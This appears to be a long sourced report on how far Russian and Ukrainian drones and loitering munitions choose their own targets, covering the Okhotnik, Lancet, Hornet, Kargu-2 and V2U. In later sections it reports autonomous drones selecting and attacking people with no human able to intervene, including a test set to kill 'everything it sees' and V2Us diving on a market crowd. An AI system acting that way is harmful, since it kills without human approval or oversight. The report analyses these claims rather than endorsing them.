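The coordinates version is more believable than the search version. Existing technology could perform the steps it describes, and it suits a bomb that an aircraft can release from too far away for its own camera to examine the target. The search version does not identify a sensor or any recognition software. A headquarters would also be hard for a detector to learn to recognize, since it may be an office block, a bunker or a few tents with vehicles nearby. According to the same report, ground operators then controlled every stage of flight on all of Russia's drones. Automating the route would have been a modest step from there, far smaller than automating the search for headquarters. The opening claim may just be shorthand for a drone that flies by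 itself to targets people have given it.

The report described an upgrade whose design had only begun. It is evidence of what Russian industry hoped for in 2020, but it can't establish what an Altius flying in late 2026 can do.

### What people have claimed for the Okhotnik

The earliest claims were about flight. The Okhotnik first flew in August 2019, and it flew with a Su-57 on 27 September. Trevithick (2019) explained in *Watch Russia’s S-70 Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle Fly With An Su-57* that Russia saw one of the drone's future roles as a "loyal wingman", which accompanies a crewed fighter and works with it. IDSA's *S-70 Okhotnik UCAV Debuts on the Russia–Ukraine Battlefield*, a 2023 commentary from an Indian defence institute, calls the September flight the drone's first autonomous flight test and says it lasted about half an hour. A drone can fly autonomously in this way without being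 able to recognise a target.

According to Pickrell, an unnamed source in the aircraft industry told the state news agency TASS in August 2020 that the defence ministry had proposed using the Okhotnik as a long-range interceptor, which would wait well forward and attack aircraft before they came near Russian air defences. The source called the drone "fully autonomous" and said it would "independently search for certain types of targets, report on them, and attack".

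Reporting a target before attacking it could mean asking a person for permission or just informing headquarters. The same source said that ground stations and crewed fighters would coordinate the drone in battle, so a person could still make the decision to attack. If nobody had to reply to the drone's report, the engagement would be autonomous under the US directive, because people would have set only the type of target.

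In interception, a recognition error could mean an attack on a passenger aircraft, because the Okhotnik's proposed targets included tankers and airborne early-warning planes, many of which are converted airliners. The sky has less clutter than farmland, which might make interception easier than searching for a launcher, but the drone would still have to distinguish these military planes from airliners. An interceptor might do this by checking radio identification signals or radar emissions, but the source did not explain how the Okhotnik would do it.

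Samuel Bendett, an American analyst who studies Russian military autonomy, told Pickrell that full autonomy was "more of a conceptual statement", a goal for the industry and a signal to other countries. He said Russia was at the time keeping a human in the loop for the final decision. Russian developers were working towards an arrangement in which the machine would select and evaluate targets and a human operator would decide whether to attack. Bendett also thought the debate was moving into a grey area in which the human role would shrink. Pickrell added that it was unclear how autonomous the Okhotnik then was, if at all.

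By 2021, the public account was that a pilot would choose what the Okhotnik struck. In Popular Science's *Russian fighter pilots could soon fly alongside bomb-filled combat drones*, Bendett said that, according to the Russian military establishment, a pilot aboard the Su-57 would have the "final say". The two aircraft would share sensor and targeting data. The defence ministry also promised onboard AI, which Bendett said was meant to make command, control and scouting faster and more resilient. These claims are compatible, since an Okhotnik flying ahead could find and label objects and send the results back for the pilot to choose from.

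Later statements tended to be more enthusiastic about AI and less specific about its use. In October 2025 the reserve colonel Roman Nasonov called the Okhotnik "packed" with artificial intelligence, in www1.ru's *Colonel Reveals Characteristics of S-70 "Okhotnik" Drone for Su-57 Fighter*. His examples were calculating flight data in real time and evading anti-aircraft missiles in a range of ways, neither of which involves choosing a target. His figures for the aircraft are also doubtful. He gave it a 14-metre wingspan and a speed of 1,400 kilometres an hour, while other accounts give 19 or 20 metres and 1,000 kilometres an hour.

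*High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (Zysk, 2023) describes a distinction in Russian military writing between "automation", which covers remote-controlled and semi-autonomous weapons, and "intellectualisation", the addition of machine learning and related techniques. Russia has built automatic weapons since Soviet times but is much less advanced in intellectualisation. A flight computer that works out an evasive turn could belong to either category, and it is unclear from Nasonov's use of "AI" which he meant.

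Engineers writing for a professional audience were more cautious. In a Russian journal of military economics, Dolzhenkov, Chunikhin, Voronov and colleagues (2025) argued that the air force needed a new class of reconnaissance and strike drone to reach targets 100 to 500 kilometres behind the front. These drones would act autonomously and in large groups. They defined autonomy as a system's ability to carry out a task without step-by-step instructions, which includes choosing a target but also much else. They wrote that the drones would need far more onboard computing power and perhaps a new design for their electronics. The proposal suggests that Russian specialists did not regard autonomous strike as a solved problem in 2025, but it concerns a future generation of aircraft and doesn't show what the Okhotnik lacks.

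In 2026 attention moved to the crewed aircraft that would control the drone. The retired general Vladimir Popov suggested pairing it with the Su-30SM, an older two-seat fighter, so that one crew member could fly while the other managed drones. TSN's *Russia adopts paired drone tactic* reports his reasoning that the job would be too much for the lone pilot of a single-seat Su-57. Sukhoi had meanwhile built a two-seat Su-57, which first flew on 19 May 2026 according to MiGFlug. (IDSA had written in 2023 that a two-seat version had already flown with the Okhotnik, which can't be right if the later date is.)

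The most authoritative recent statement came on 14 August 2026 from Mikhail Strelets, the head of Sukhoi's design bureau. *Двухместный Су-57 дает подойти к реализации технологии шестого поколения*, published on the website of the defence ministry's television channel, Звезда, reports him as saying that a second cockpit would let the Su-57 serve as an airborne control post for drones. He said this was especially important for swarms and for "intelligent" systems such as the Okhotnik. He added that the aircraft would help to test combat AI, which his bureau was still developing. Rostec repeated the plan later that month, according to Lenta.ru's *«Ростех» назвал ключевые задачи двухместного Су-57* (2026).

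If Sukhoi was still developing its combat AI in August 2026 and planned to test it on a crewed fighter, then the 2020 report's description of the drone as "fully autonomous" was at best premature. Strelets did not say what the combat AI would do. It might recommend manoeuvres to a pilot, sort radar contacts or choose targets.

### Who would authorise the release of weapons

None of the 2026 statements assigns this decision to anyone. Strelets said that the second crew member would control drones, which might mean approving each strike or only giving them areas to search. MiGFlug notes that Russia has not disclosed the AI's level of autonomy or who holds decision authority. A Russian-language search found no official statement on who authorises the Okhotnik's weapon release, though one may exist in a military journal or a broadcast that such a search would miss. The clearest answer is still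 Bendett's 2021 account that the Su-57 pilot makes the final decision. Bendett, an American analyst, was summarising what Russian officials were saying "right now", and their position could have changed since.

Russia's general position on autonomous weapons also leaves open whether a person must approve each target. Zysk reports that the government officially considers the loss of meaningful human control inadmissible, but also argues that "meaningful" would be very difficult to define without politicising the question. A pilot who approves each target would satisfy that position, and a commander who sends the drone into an area and specifies what it should attack might satisfy it too.

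Even if the pilot approves each target, they will rarely see it directly. Nasonov puts the Okhotnik 100 kilometres ahead of the Su-57. At that distance the pilot judges a ground target from a picture or symbol sent by the drone, so approval depends on the radio link and on how much the drone's software has already filtered out. According to IDSA, each Su-57 would eventually command up to four Okhotniks. If all four proposed a target within the same minute, one person would have 15 seconds for each. A second crew member would make this more manageable. РИА Новости's *Двухместный Су-57 смогут использовать как пункт управления беспилотниками* (2026) quotes Strelets making a similar point, that the other pilot could concentrate on the main combat task.

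In *First Flight of Russia's S-70 Okhotnik-B UCAV*, a 2019 paper for the British defence institute RUSI, the airpower specialist Justin Bronk argued that a drone of this kind must be able to detect, classify, prioritise and engage targets without real-time human approval, because heavy jamming would be almost inevitable in a major war. He thought the targets would hardly be ambiguous, since civilians seldom operate fire-control radars or launch anti-aircraft missiles.

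That works best for targets that reveal themselves by transmitting or firing, as the Harpy's do. It is much weaker for the headquarters and communication hubs on the Altius's list, since civilians also use office buildings and radio masts. It also assumes that enemy radars differ from friendly ones, but as with tanks, they sometimes don't. Bronk gives a good reason for an air force to want a drone that can attack without approval, but that isn't evidence that any air force has built one. Bronk was also writing in 2019, when the aircraft had only just flown.

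### Weapon trials and reported strikes

In tests in January 2021, the Okhotnik dropped unguided bombs of about 500 kilograms on a range north of the Caspian Sea. According to Popular Science, the defence ministry said that the drone's navigation had made them almost as precise as guided weapons. Hitting a target with an unguided bomb requires the aircraft's position and speed, the target's position and a calculation of how the bomb will fall. On a test range, people know the target's position beforehand, so an accurate hit is good evidence that the navigation and release calculation worked but doesn't show that the drone found the target.

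Guided weapons followed in May 2022. Vranic (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, relayed a state media report, based on an unnamed source, that the drone had fired air-to-surface missiles developed for the Su-57. Vranic thought the weapon was probably the Kh-59MK2 cruise missile. Such a missile can attack a location that mission planners chose before take-off, with the drone only carrying it. An observer could not learn anything about target selection without knowing what information the drone had at launch and whether the crew had to confirm the shot.

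Reports of combat use are harder to assess. IDSA wrote that an Okhotnik reportedly struck Ukrainian military facilities in the Sumy and Kremenchuk areas on 27 June 2023, and treated this as proof that pairing it with a fighter could work. Forecast International found no further mention of the drone in Ukraine over the following months, and suspected that it had been deployed briefly, away from the main fighting. In October 2024, Jennings wrote in *Ukraine conflict*, published by Janes, that a flight that month would, if confirmed, be the Okhotnik's first known operational sortie, which implies that Janes did not count the 2023 strikes. Even if those strikes took place, the published accounts do not indicate who chose the targets.

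### The loss over Ukraine in October 2024

The best-documented event involving the Okhotnik occurred on 5 October 2024, when a Russian fighter shot one down over eastern Ukraine and the wreck fell on Ukrainian-held ground near Kostiantynivka. Euromaidan Press identifies the fighter as a Su-57, though Jennings could not confirm the type from the video. Unnamed defence ministry officials told Russian news channels that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and that the accompanying aircraft had shot it down for safety reasons.

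Photographs of the crash site showed what looked like the nose of a glide bomb. Jennings concluded that the drone was on a combat mission, but it could also have been on a weapons trial over the battlefield. Euromaidan Press calls the flight a combat trial. Either way, Russia had sent an armed prototype close to the front, and its crew had apparently lost control of it.

The cause is still unknown. Jamming may have cut the link to the operators or upset the drone's navigation, or something on board may have broken. Großwald reads the incident as a sign that the command link was immature. That is plausible, but a fault in the flight controls could also send an aircraft the wrong way while its radio was working.

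If the link did fail, the drone should have had a procedure to follow, such as returning to base or circling until contact resumed. Either it had none, the procedure did not work, or a navigation error sent the aircraft the wrong way while it was following the procedure. Returning home is far simpler than telling a launcher from a tractor, so the loss is evidence against descriptions of the Okhotnik as a mature autonomous aircraft. It is weaker evidence about target selection, because a program that recognises vehicles could work well on an aircraft that has lost its way.

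Sukhoi continued work on the Okhotnik. Euromaidan Press reports that satellite images showed one at a state test centre south-east of Moscow in April, August and October 2025. The number remaining is uncertain. The same article refers at one point to a single surviving prototype, out of two that could fly, and elsewhere to about four built in all.

### What wreckage can reveal about onboard AI

The crash let Ukraine check the claims against the hardware. Its intelligence service found dozens of Western microelectronic parts, including some made by the American companies Analog Devices, Texas Instruments and Xilinx-AMD. Euromaidan Press' account of the wreckage does not mention an image-recognition computer or any targeting software.

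That is weak evidence that there was none. Ukraine publicised the parts to show that Russia was evading sanctions, so the public list names the chips' makers but includes little about what the chips did. Xilinx, for example, is known for programmable chips, which engineers use in radars and radios as well as to run neural networks. The crash may also have destroyed some equipment, and intelligence officers might have kept important findings secret.

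A prototype may also lack equipment that its makers plan for the production model. The drone could also have sent its sensor data to recognition software on the Su-57 or at a ground station. Jennings notes that Russian officials have described the Okhotnik as a "sensor-amplifier" that flies ahead of the fighter and sends information back to its pilot. If the drone is used this way, much of the analysis could happen elsewhere.

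If investigators had found a powerful image-recognition computer, it would support the claim that the drone could label targets in flight, but not the claim that it could attack them without approval. To test the second claim, they would need to examine the software that connects recognition to weapon release and establish whether it waits for a signal from a person.

Bondar describes several recovered Orions that lacked the computing hardware to recognise targets in flight. They are better evidence than a single heavily damaged prototype with an incomplete public inventory. Kronshtadt, which makes the Orion and Mushtra-E, advertised AI in a workstation on the ground, so the finding does not quite refute its advertisement. It does undermine the impression that the Orion itself could recognise targets, and it is a reason to ask where the computer running the Okhotnik's promised AI would be.

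### Decisions in the weapon, and a simulated strike

The target-selection software can be in the weapon a heavy drone drops instead of in the drone itself. The S-71M, a Russian air-launched weapon, reportedly decides on attacks itself. If so, the crew of the launching aircraft could approve the release without approving the target, because the weapon would choose the target later in flight. A rule giving the Su-57 pilot the final say would then need to specify what the pilot is deciding.

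Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN write that Ukrainian intelligence has reported Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose their own targets. As a warring party, Ukraine has an interest in publicising such threats, but it also has wreckage to examine. The report is some reason to take such weapons seriously, but it does not confirm what any particular model can do or prove that a weapon has chosen its own target in combat.

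The United States has a comparable project in trials with the MQ-20 Avenger, a jet drone from General Atomics. In 2025 a pilot controlled both an F-22 fighter and an MQ-20 during one flight, according to TSN, and at least one similar flight followed in early 2026. A January 2026 test of the MQ-20 ended in a simulated strike. Simulation can show whether the drone reaches the point of attack correctly and how quickly, but not how it would perform against real targets that hide among civilian objects, or whether commanders would trust it with live weapons. The Okhotnik, by contrast, has released real bombs and missiles, but Russia has published nothing to show that AI played any part in choosing their targets.

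## Loitering munitions whose operator chooses the target

Outsiders know far more about loitering munitions than about the Okhotnik, because Russia and Ukraine launch hundreds of them every month, film the strikes and take apart each other's wreckage. On the available evidence, an operator usually chooses the target and software helps with the approach.

### From first sighting to final dive

According to Bondar, an attack with the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition made by ZALA Aero, usually starts with a reconnaissance drone that finds possible targets and sends its video to a ground station. The crew there selects a target, works out its coordinates and sends them to the Lancet with pictures of the target, before launch or before the final approach. When the Lancet arrives, its operator can look at the target again through the munition's camera.

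Other crews search with the munition's camera from the start. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) identifies four points at which the operator of a munition such as the Harop can control it. The operator chooses the area where it circles, can redirect it in flight, inspects the target before authorising the attack, and can call the attack off if the situation changes.

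With terminal lock-on, the operator can no longer turn the drone away once the link is lost. Suppose the operator has locked on to a lorry, jamming cuts the link, and a bus then pulls up beside it. The drone still hits the lorry and may kill the people on the bus. A human approved this engagement, but based on a picture that was some seconds old by the time of the strike.

How old the operator's decision is when the drone strikes depends partly on the distance at which the software can lock on. In its 2025 study of Ukrainian drones, CSIS reported that recognition ranges had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. At 200 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in about 5 seconds, 1 kilometre in 18 seconds and 2 kilometres in 36. A longer lock-on range helps against jammers that reach further from the target, but it lengthens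 the time during which nobody may be able to stop the attack.

Russian developers report similar progress. In TASS's *Moscow-based specialists develop AI technology making UAVs invulnerable to e-warfare*, an unnamed defence-industry source put the lock-on range of the Boomerang, a radio-controlled attack drone, at up to 1 kilometre, compared with 200 metres for early versions. The source said the drone keeps pursuing the target its operator picked even if the video fails. If the link still works during the approach, the operator can move the aim to a tank's track or a particular window without leaving automatic mode. Jamming can still defeat the drone before its operator has found a target to lock on to, so the headline's "invulnerable" is too strong.

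Bode and Watts recommend that states develop munitions that deactivate or destroy themselves when they lose contact with the operator. In the example, that would save the people on the bus. But it would also remove the benefit of terminal lock-on, so armies that adopted lock-on to beat jamming have little reason to agree.

### The Lancet's software and its record

The Lancet-3 weighs 12 kilograms and, in the version Bode and Watts describe, has a range of 40 kilometres and can fly for 40 minutes. Its maker, ZALA Aero, discloses little about its military software. The most specific account comes from a Lancet operator, who told an interviewer that in the last phase of an attack he can switch on an aid called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job", even against fast-moving armoured vehicles.

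Bondar traces the name Ira to IRRA, a program on ZALA Aero's civilian drones that spots fires, floods and damaged equipment in live video, and infers that the military drones use the same software. This inference is plausible but rests largely on the similar name. If it is right, the Lancet may carry software that can classify objects as well as follow them. The operator, however, described using Ira to refine the final approach, when he would already have chosen the target.

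Lock-on has sometimes failed. According to the Institute for the Study of War, footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle, then veering off at the last moment into a pile of debris. The drone therefore hit something other than the target its operator had presumably chosen.

ZALA Aero has since claimed success against a more difficult target, a Magura V7, a fast Ukrainian uncrewed boat that reportedly carried Sidewinder anti-aircraft missiles. If the Lancet's software followed a moving boat without help, it had improved a good deal since the debris pile. Ukrainian technical specialists doubted this and told CSIS that the Lancet's manoeuvres in the footage looked as if a person had steered it to the end. The matter is unresolved, because Ukraine is a party to the war and a video is limited evidence. The dispute is about whether software or a person steered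 the Lancet, and an operator could have chosen the boat in either case.

A stronger claim followed after debris from a drone fell near the Independence Monument in central Kyiv on 16 March 2026. Kyiv Post relayed a report by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express that the drone was a Lancet with autonomous AI, as well as Ukrainian officials' statements that it could not have been one. Militarnyi's *Russia Attacks Kyiv With Unidentified Drone With X-Shaped Wings* (2026) gives the main objection, which is that central Kyiv is more than 200 kilometres from the Russian border, while the Lancet's developers give its maximum range as 130 kilometres. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, suggested that a Shahed-type drone had dropped the debris as part of an information operation.

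Ukrainian military intelligence then identified the wreckage as a Lancet, according to UNN's *The GUR confirmed Lancet debris during a Russian attack* (2026). Beskrestnov's revised explanation, reported in Sereda's *How the wreckage of the 'Lancet' ended up on Maidan*, is that Russian crews removed the warheads from 40 Lancets to extend their range and waited for a wind blowing towards the capital.

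It is still uncertain what the onboard software could do. NV's *Ukraine's intelligence reports major upgrades to Russian Lancet drone* says the modifications included efforts to add autonomous targeting with AI. In TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv*, the retired major Oleksii Hetman said such a drone searches the ground for an object that matches a picture in its memory. He was describing this kind of weapon in general, and the article does not suggest he had examined the wreck. UNN, however, reported that an operator guides the Lancet. If Beskrestnov's later account is right, the drone had no warhead and flew to Kyiv on a tailwind, so its arrival is not evidence that it could choose a target.

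### The KUB-BLA

ZALA Aero also makes the KUB-BLA, a loitering munition that can fly for 30 minutes and reportedly hit only stationary targets. Russian forces used it against Kyiv in March 2022. Ukrainian officials said one carrying a kilogram of explosives and metal ball bearings set fire to the roof of a tall building in Podil, a historic district of churches, museums and apartment blocks.

Many English-language reports said that the KUB used AI to recognise and classify targets. Bode and Watts traced this claim to a fact sheet from Kalashnikov, the arms group behind ZALA Aero, about a recognition system that ZALA Aero was developing. The fact sheet does not mention the KUB.

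Kalashnikov's description of the KUB does not make clear who chooses its targets. The company says the munition attacks coordinates that are "set manually or based on an image from a target guidance payload". Bode and Watts read this as two modes. In one, the operator enters coordinates. In the other, the operator loads images of a type of target and the munition searches for a match. It is unclear whether anyone checks the match before the strike. If nobody does, the KUB selects its own target in that mode. But Kalashnikov's phrase could also mean that an operator picks a point in a live camera picture, in which case a person would still choose the target.

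### The Molniya and the cost of lock-on

The standard Molniya has made terminal lock-on common. Civilian engineers and volunteers first built it from foam and plywood in garage workshops, and it appeared at the front in 2024. The Russian state then paid to expand production. The Molniya-2 can fly up to 80 kilometres, and according to Bondar every version now in mass production has basic AI functions. The standard Molniya's tracker does not classify objects, so the operator alone identifies the target. The Molniya that reportedly chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia could evidently do more than the standard version.

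Bondar gives the Molniya's initial cost as about $300, rising to about $5,000 with better optics and a satellite link for reconnaissance. A Lancet costs about $50,000. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Russia can afford to lose Molniyas in larger numbers, but launch figures without hit rates don't show which weapon destroys more for the money.

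### How much lock-on improves the hit rate

Jamming has made manual control unreliable. In July 2024 Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence companies, said that most units flying first-person-view drones hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time. New pilots might manage only 10 per cent, he said, and he predicted that drones operated by AI would hit about 80 per cent of the time, according to a Reuters report carried by Kyiv Post. *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* (Nover) gives the same figures but also takes them from Reuters, so it is not independent confirmation.

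CSIS reported that success rates rose from 10–20 per cent under manual control to 70–80 per cent with autonomous navigation, which in its usage includes the last stretch to the target. It also said that crews often needed only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These claims roughly agree, because if each drone succeeds with probability *p*, a crew needs 1/*p* drones on average for one hit, which is 5 to 10 at the lower rates and about 1.3 at the higher ones. But CSIS added that precision was not very high, and that Ukrainian forces expected a strike only within a "reasonable radius", which is easier to achieve than hitting a specific point on the target.

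People who use or build the drones have given mixed reports. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* attributes that figure to developers, but reports that a National Guard drone commander who had tested the technology got less consistent results. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who in May 2025 called the technology "raw", saying that drones had trouble following moving targets and that the cameras on first-person-view drones could not recognise a target at 500 metres. That distance is half the average CSIS reported, perhaps because CSIS included drones with better cameras.

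Lock-on clearly helps in some cases. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot described a strike at 20 kilometres, on what appeared to be a Russian tank, that he said his crew could not have made without the extra guidance. Measuring the average benefit would require comparing manual and assisted crews against similar targets under similar jamming, and none of these figures appears to come from such a trial.

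### Coloured boxes and the Hornet

Footage from Ukraine's Azov Corps shows how an operator can approve a target on screen. benborges.xyz's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* summarises the German newspaper Bild's late-2025 analysis of the footage. The software draws green boxes around potential targets and purple ones around targets it has already recognised. A target's box turns red when the operator approves an attack with the cursor. The software can track several objects at once, and the operator sets the priorities. Sergey Sumlenny, who runs a research centre in Berlin, told Bild that Ukraine was not yet using fully automatic strikes because the front was so chaotic that drones might hit friendly equipment.

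Red squares also appear in videos of the Hornet, an American-designed munition that Azov and other Ukrainian units use against Russian supply lorries. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a translated France 24 investigation, puts the Hornet's price at $6,000 and its range at more than 100 kilometres. In many videos, a lorry comes into view, a red square appears around it and the drone dives. The article describes the drone as marking its own target, but if the Hornet uses the colours Bild described, the square means an operator has just approved the attack.

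France 24's reporters could not establish which it was. The maker, Perennial Autonomy, declined to comment on how the drone is piloted, and the Ukrainian army did not answer. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told them the Hornet could recognise and select a Russian lorry or armoured vehicle even without a link to its pilot, but he too said AI's precise role was unclear.

An Azov officer gave a fuller answer in June 2026, in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. Units send Hornets and other drones along their own sections of road in "hunting mode", and intelligence staff tell them which types of vehicle and cargo to look for. The officer said the software could recognise and attack a target without the operator, which let a crew launch several drones at once. The officer also said that a person "usually"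 takes the final decision, which allows for exceptions, but then said that unit policy leaves it "exclusively" to the operator.

The policy matters most when a Hornet loses its link before anyone has approved a target. The drone could then abandon the attack, as the policy implies, or choose a lorry by itself, as Barros says it can. Azov has tried to make such losses rarer by fitting Starlink satellite terminals and other communication systems that the officer would not name. Its modified drones reach up to 250 kilometres. If crews follow the policy, a person approves each attack, although the weapon could also carry out attacks autonomously.

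### The operator's changing role

In 2023 Bode and Watts found a similar combination of human approval and unused capability in many loitering munitions. They catalogued 24 types, which at least 16 states had acquired. Makers advertised most as needing a person's approval, and most as letting the operator abort an attack. Yet the munitions appeared to have a latent ability to identify and strike targets without further human intervention, and at least eight seemed to have some form of target recognition software.

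Bode and Watts argue that this has already reduced the quality of human control. An operator who once had to find the target may now only have to confirm what the software suggests, often close to the fighting and with little time to think. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, could make control "more nominal than meaningful".

Bode and Watts's catalogue draws on brochures, official releases and press reports, so it is better evidence of how companies design and advertise these weapons than of how operators behave. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how crews use the weapons. Whether control has declined also depends on the comparison. A Harop operator has more control than the crew that launches a Harpy, or than a mortar crew that cannot call back a shell. But an operator who approves one suggestion after another may have less control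 than a pilot who found the target unaided.

Two assessments in 2025 concluded that people still chose the targets in the war in Ukraine. CSIS found that engagement decisions on the Ukrainian side "remain squarely in the human domain" and that operators could override autonomous functions. AI-enhanced drones were still rare. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year.

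The Institute for the Study of War found that drones still needed an operator to identify targets, and said that neither army had used AI drones at scale by June 2025. The developers of the Tyuvik, a light Russian attack drone that had just entered serial production, said that it struck autonomously after operators had determined the target. However, the institute noted reports of one Russian drone, flying in groups, that needed no operator to authorise a strike.

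Bondar's judgement on the V2U, published in April 2026, marked a change on the Russian side. Ukraine's position had also changed. In 2025 CSIS said that autonomy was absent from the battlefield mainly because the technology was immature. A year later, the Azov officer described drones that could attack without approval and a unit policy against allowing it.

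## Attacks in which the drone reportedly chose the target itself

Azov's crews are supposed to approve every Hornet strike, although the drone can apparently attack without them. In a few other cases, investigators, officials or manufacturers say that no person chose or approved the particular target. An attack is fully autonomous only if the software selected the target and nobody could approve or stop the attack after launch. Evidence of one condition does not prove the other. A Shahed, for example, may have no link to an operator, but it does not select its target.

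### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country, described its use after forces aligned with the government in Tripoli began an offensive in March 2020. The panel wrote that larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

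The word "find" suggests that the drone looked for its own target, but the panel was describing how users had programmed the weapons, and in this passage it did not identify any particular strike by a Kargu-2. Because the panel wrote "or", it is also unclear whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted aircraft hit any given convoy. Even if it was a Kargu-2, a person may have been flying it. Operators can fly the drone manually or let it steer itself by machine vision, according to an article from The Verge reproduced in the International Committee of the Red Cross's online casebook.

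That article also read the panel as saying that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the panel's text, the phrase directly follows a mention of Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems and apparently refers to those systems. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal commentary, concluded that the panel had not said for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

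STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). The company had a reason to understate the capability, because the panel had listed the drone's transfer to Libya as a breach of the embargo. The panel's account is good evidence that the Kargu-2 reached Libya, but much weaker evidence that one chose its own target there.

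### The Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar

Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, has given a much more explicit account of drones attacking people without human control. He was the source for New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026), which reported that a test two years earlier had used drones set to destroy anything in a given area.

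According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the test used ten quadcopters programmed to fly 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes. They then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which the software searched for targets. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying there was no video feed and "no connection to the drone at all".

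If this is accurate, the engagement was fully autonomous. People chose the area, the software chose what to attack inside it, and nobody could intervene. Kokhanovskyy said that "everything it sees will be killed", which would include wounded or surrendering soldiers. He did not explain whether or how the software distinguished soldiers from other people.

The evidence that the drones killed anyone is indirect. According to a summary of the New Scientist article by the website AI Directory, human-piloted drones checked the area afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. This may be why accounts of the result differ. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) gives two dead soldiers, while dev.ua reports several and a destroyed truck.

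Artillery, mines and piloted drones were also killing soldiers on that part of the front. To rule out those causes, the team would have needed pictures of the same ground taken shortly before the test, or fragments of its own warheads beside the bodies. Because the video is missing, nobody can say what the rest of the ten drones hit either.

The date is uncertain too. AVBrief puts the test in 2024, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) narrows this to around the middle of the year. But Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* places it both "about two years ago" and during the Ukrainian counteroffensive, which was in 2023. By mid-2024, Russia was the side attacking around Chasiv Yar. Checking the claim against military records would first require knowing the year.

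Komersant Ukrainian also quotes the military expert Roman Svitan, who said "Terminator" is software that switches on when a drone loses its link. That would make it a fallback for a drone that a person had been flying, whereas Kokhanovskyy described a switch planned before launch. Svitan was commenting on the technology and does not appear to have taken part in the test, so Kokhanovskyy's account of what his company did is more reliable.

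Small Wars Journal first wrote that the manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings. By August it was writing "if confirmed", which is more accurate, because Ukraine's government has not confirmed the killings and the only named witness is Kokhanovskyy, whose company ran the test. He has a commercial interest in showing that autonomy works, since he wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only for the last step. However, a maker inventing a success might have claimed more than a couple of bodies found afterwards.

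Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test, and he blames official restrictions. According to dev.ua, the government currently bars AI from the final stage of attacks on people. Tom's Hardware cites an academic who concluded instead that the test must have shown that drones fight better with people in control. Either explanation would fit, so the lack of a second test is weak evidence of how well the drones performed. The test may also not have been the first autonomous attack, because dev.ua mentions reports from 2023 of Ukrainian drones that found and attacked vehicles by themselves.

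### The V2U before and after it lost its modem

Investigators have had far more material to examine on the V2U, a small Russian loitering munition that crews launch from a catapult. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* dates its first known combat use to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day by mid-May, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, who later commented on the Lancet debris in Kyiv.

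In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said the V2U could use AI to search for and select targets. It also said an operator could watch the drone's video and fly it over a mobile phone network link that used a Ukrainian SIM card. With the V2U of that period, as with the Hornet, software could reportedly choose the target, but a person could do so instead. The wreckage could not show whether software or a person had chosen the target on a particular flight.

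Bondar reports that V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile network, but those it intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. This is the strongest evidence for her judgement that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat, because a drone without communications cannot receive approval for a strike or an order to stop.

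Removing the modem makes the V2U immune to jamming of its control link and ends its dependence on a Ukrainian phone network. But a drone that sends nothing back and destroys itself gives its developers very little data for training the software. Beskrestnov thought that Russia was using the V2U's daily flights to improve the AI. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that this would work only if the Russians recovered the drones or received their data some other way.

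The missing modem doesn't show that the software chose the target without further evidence from the V2U's software or behaviour. The V2U can navigate by camera, so a crew could send it to fixed coordinates without any link. Bondar also describes a reconnaissance version with a parachute for landing and extra batteries in place of the warhead. This version could store its pictures until it landed, so it might not need a modem either.

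### Seven drones over Velykyi Burluk

The main evidence about the V2U's behaviour comes from the village of Velykyi Burluk, in the Kharkiv region. On 24 May 2025, according to Calibre Defence, Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had circled above the village and then dived towards cars and people at a market. According to Long War Journal, the drones had apparently detected vehicles outside a branch of the Ukrainian parcel company Nova Poshta and people nearby. Bondar writes that the drones departed from a planned mission after detecting the crowd, and treats this as a sign that they selected targets and made decisions as a group.

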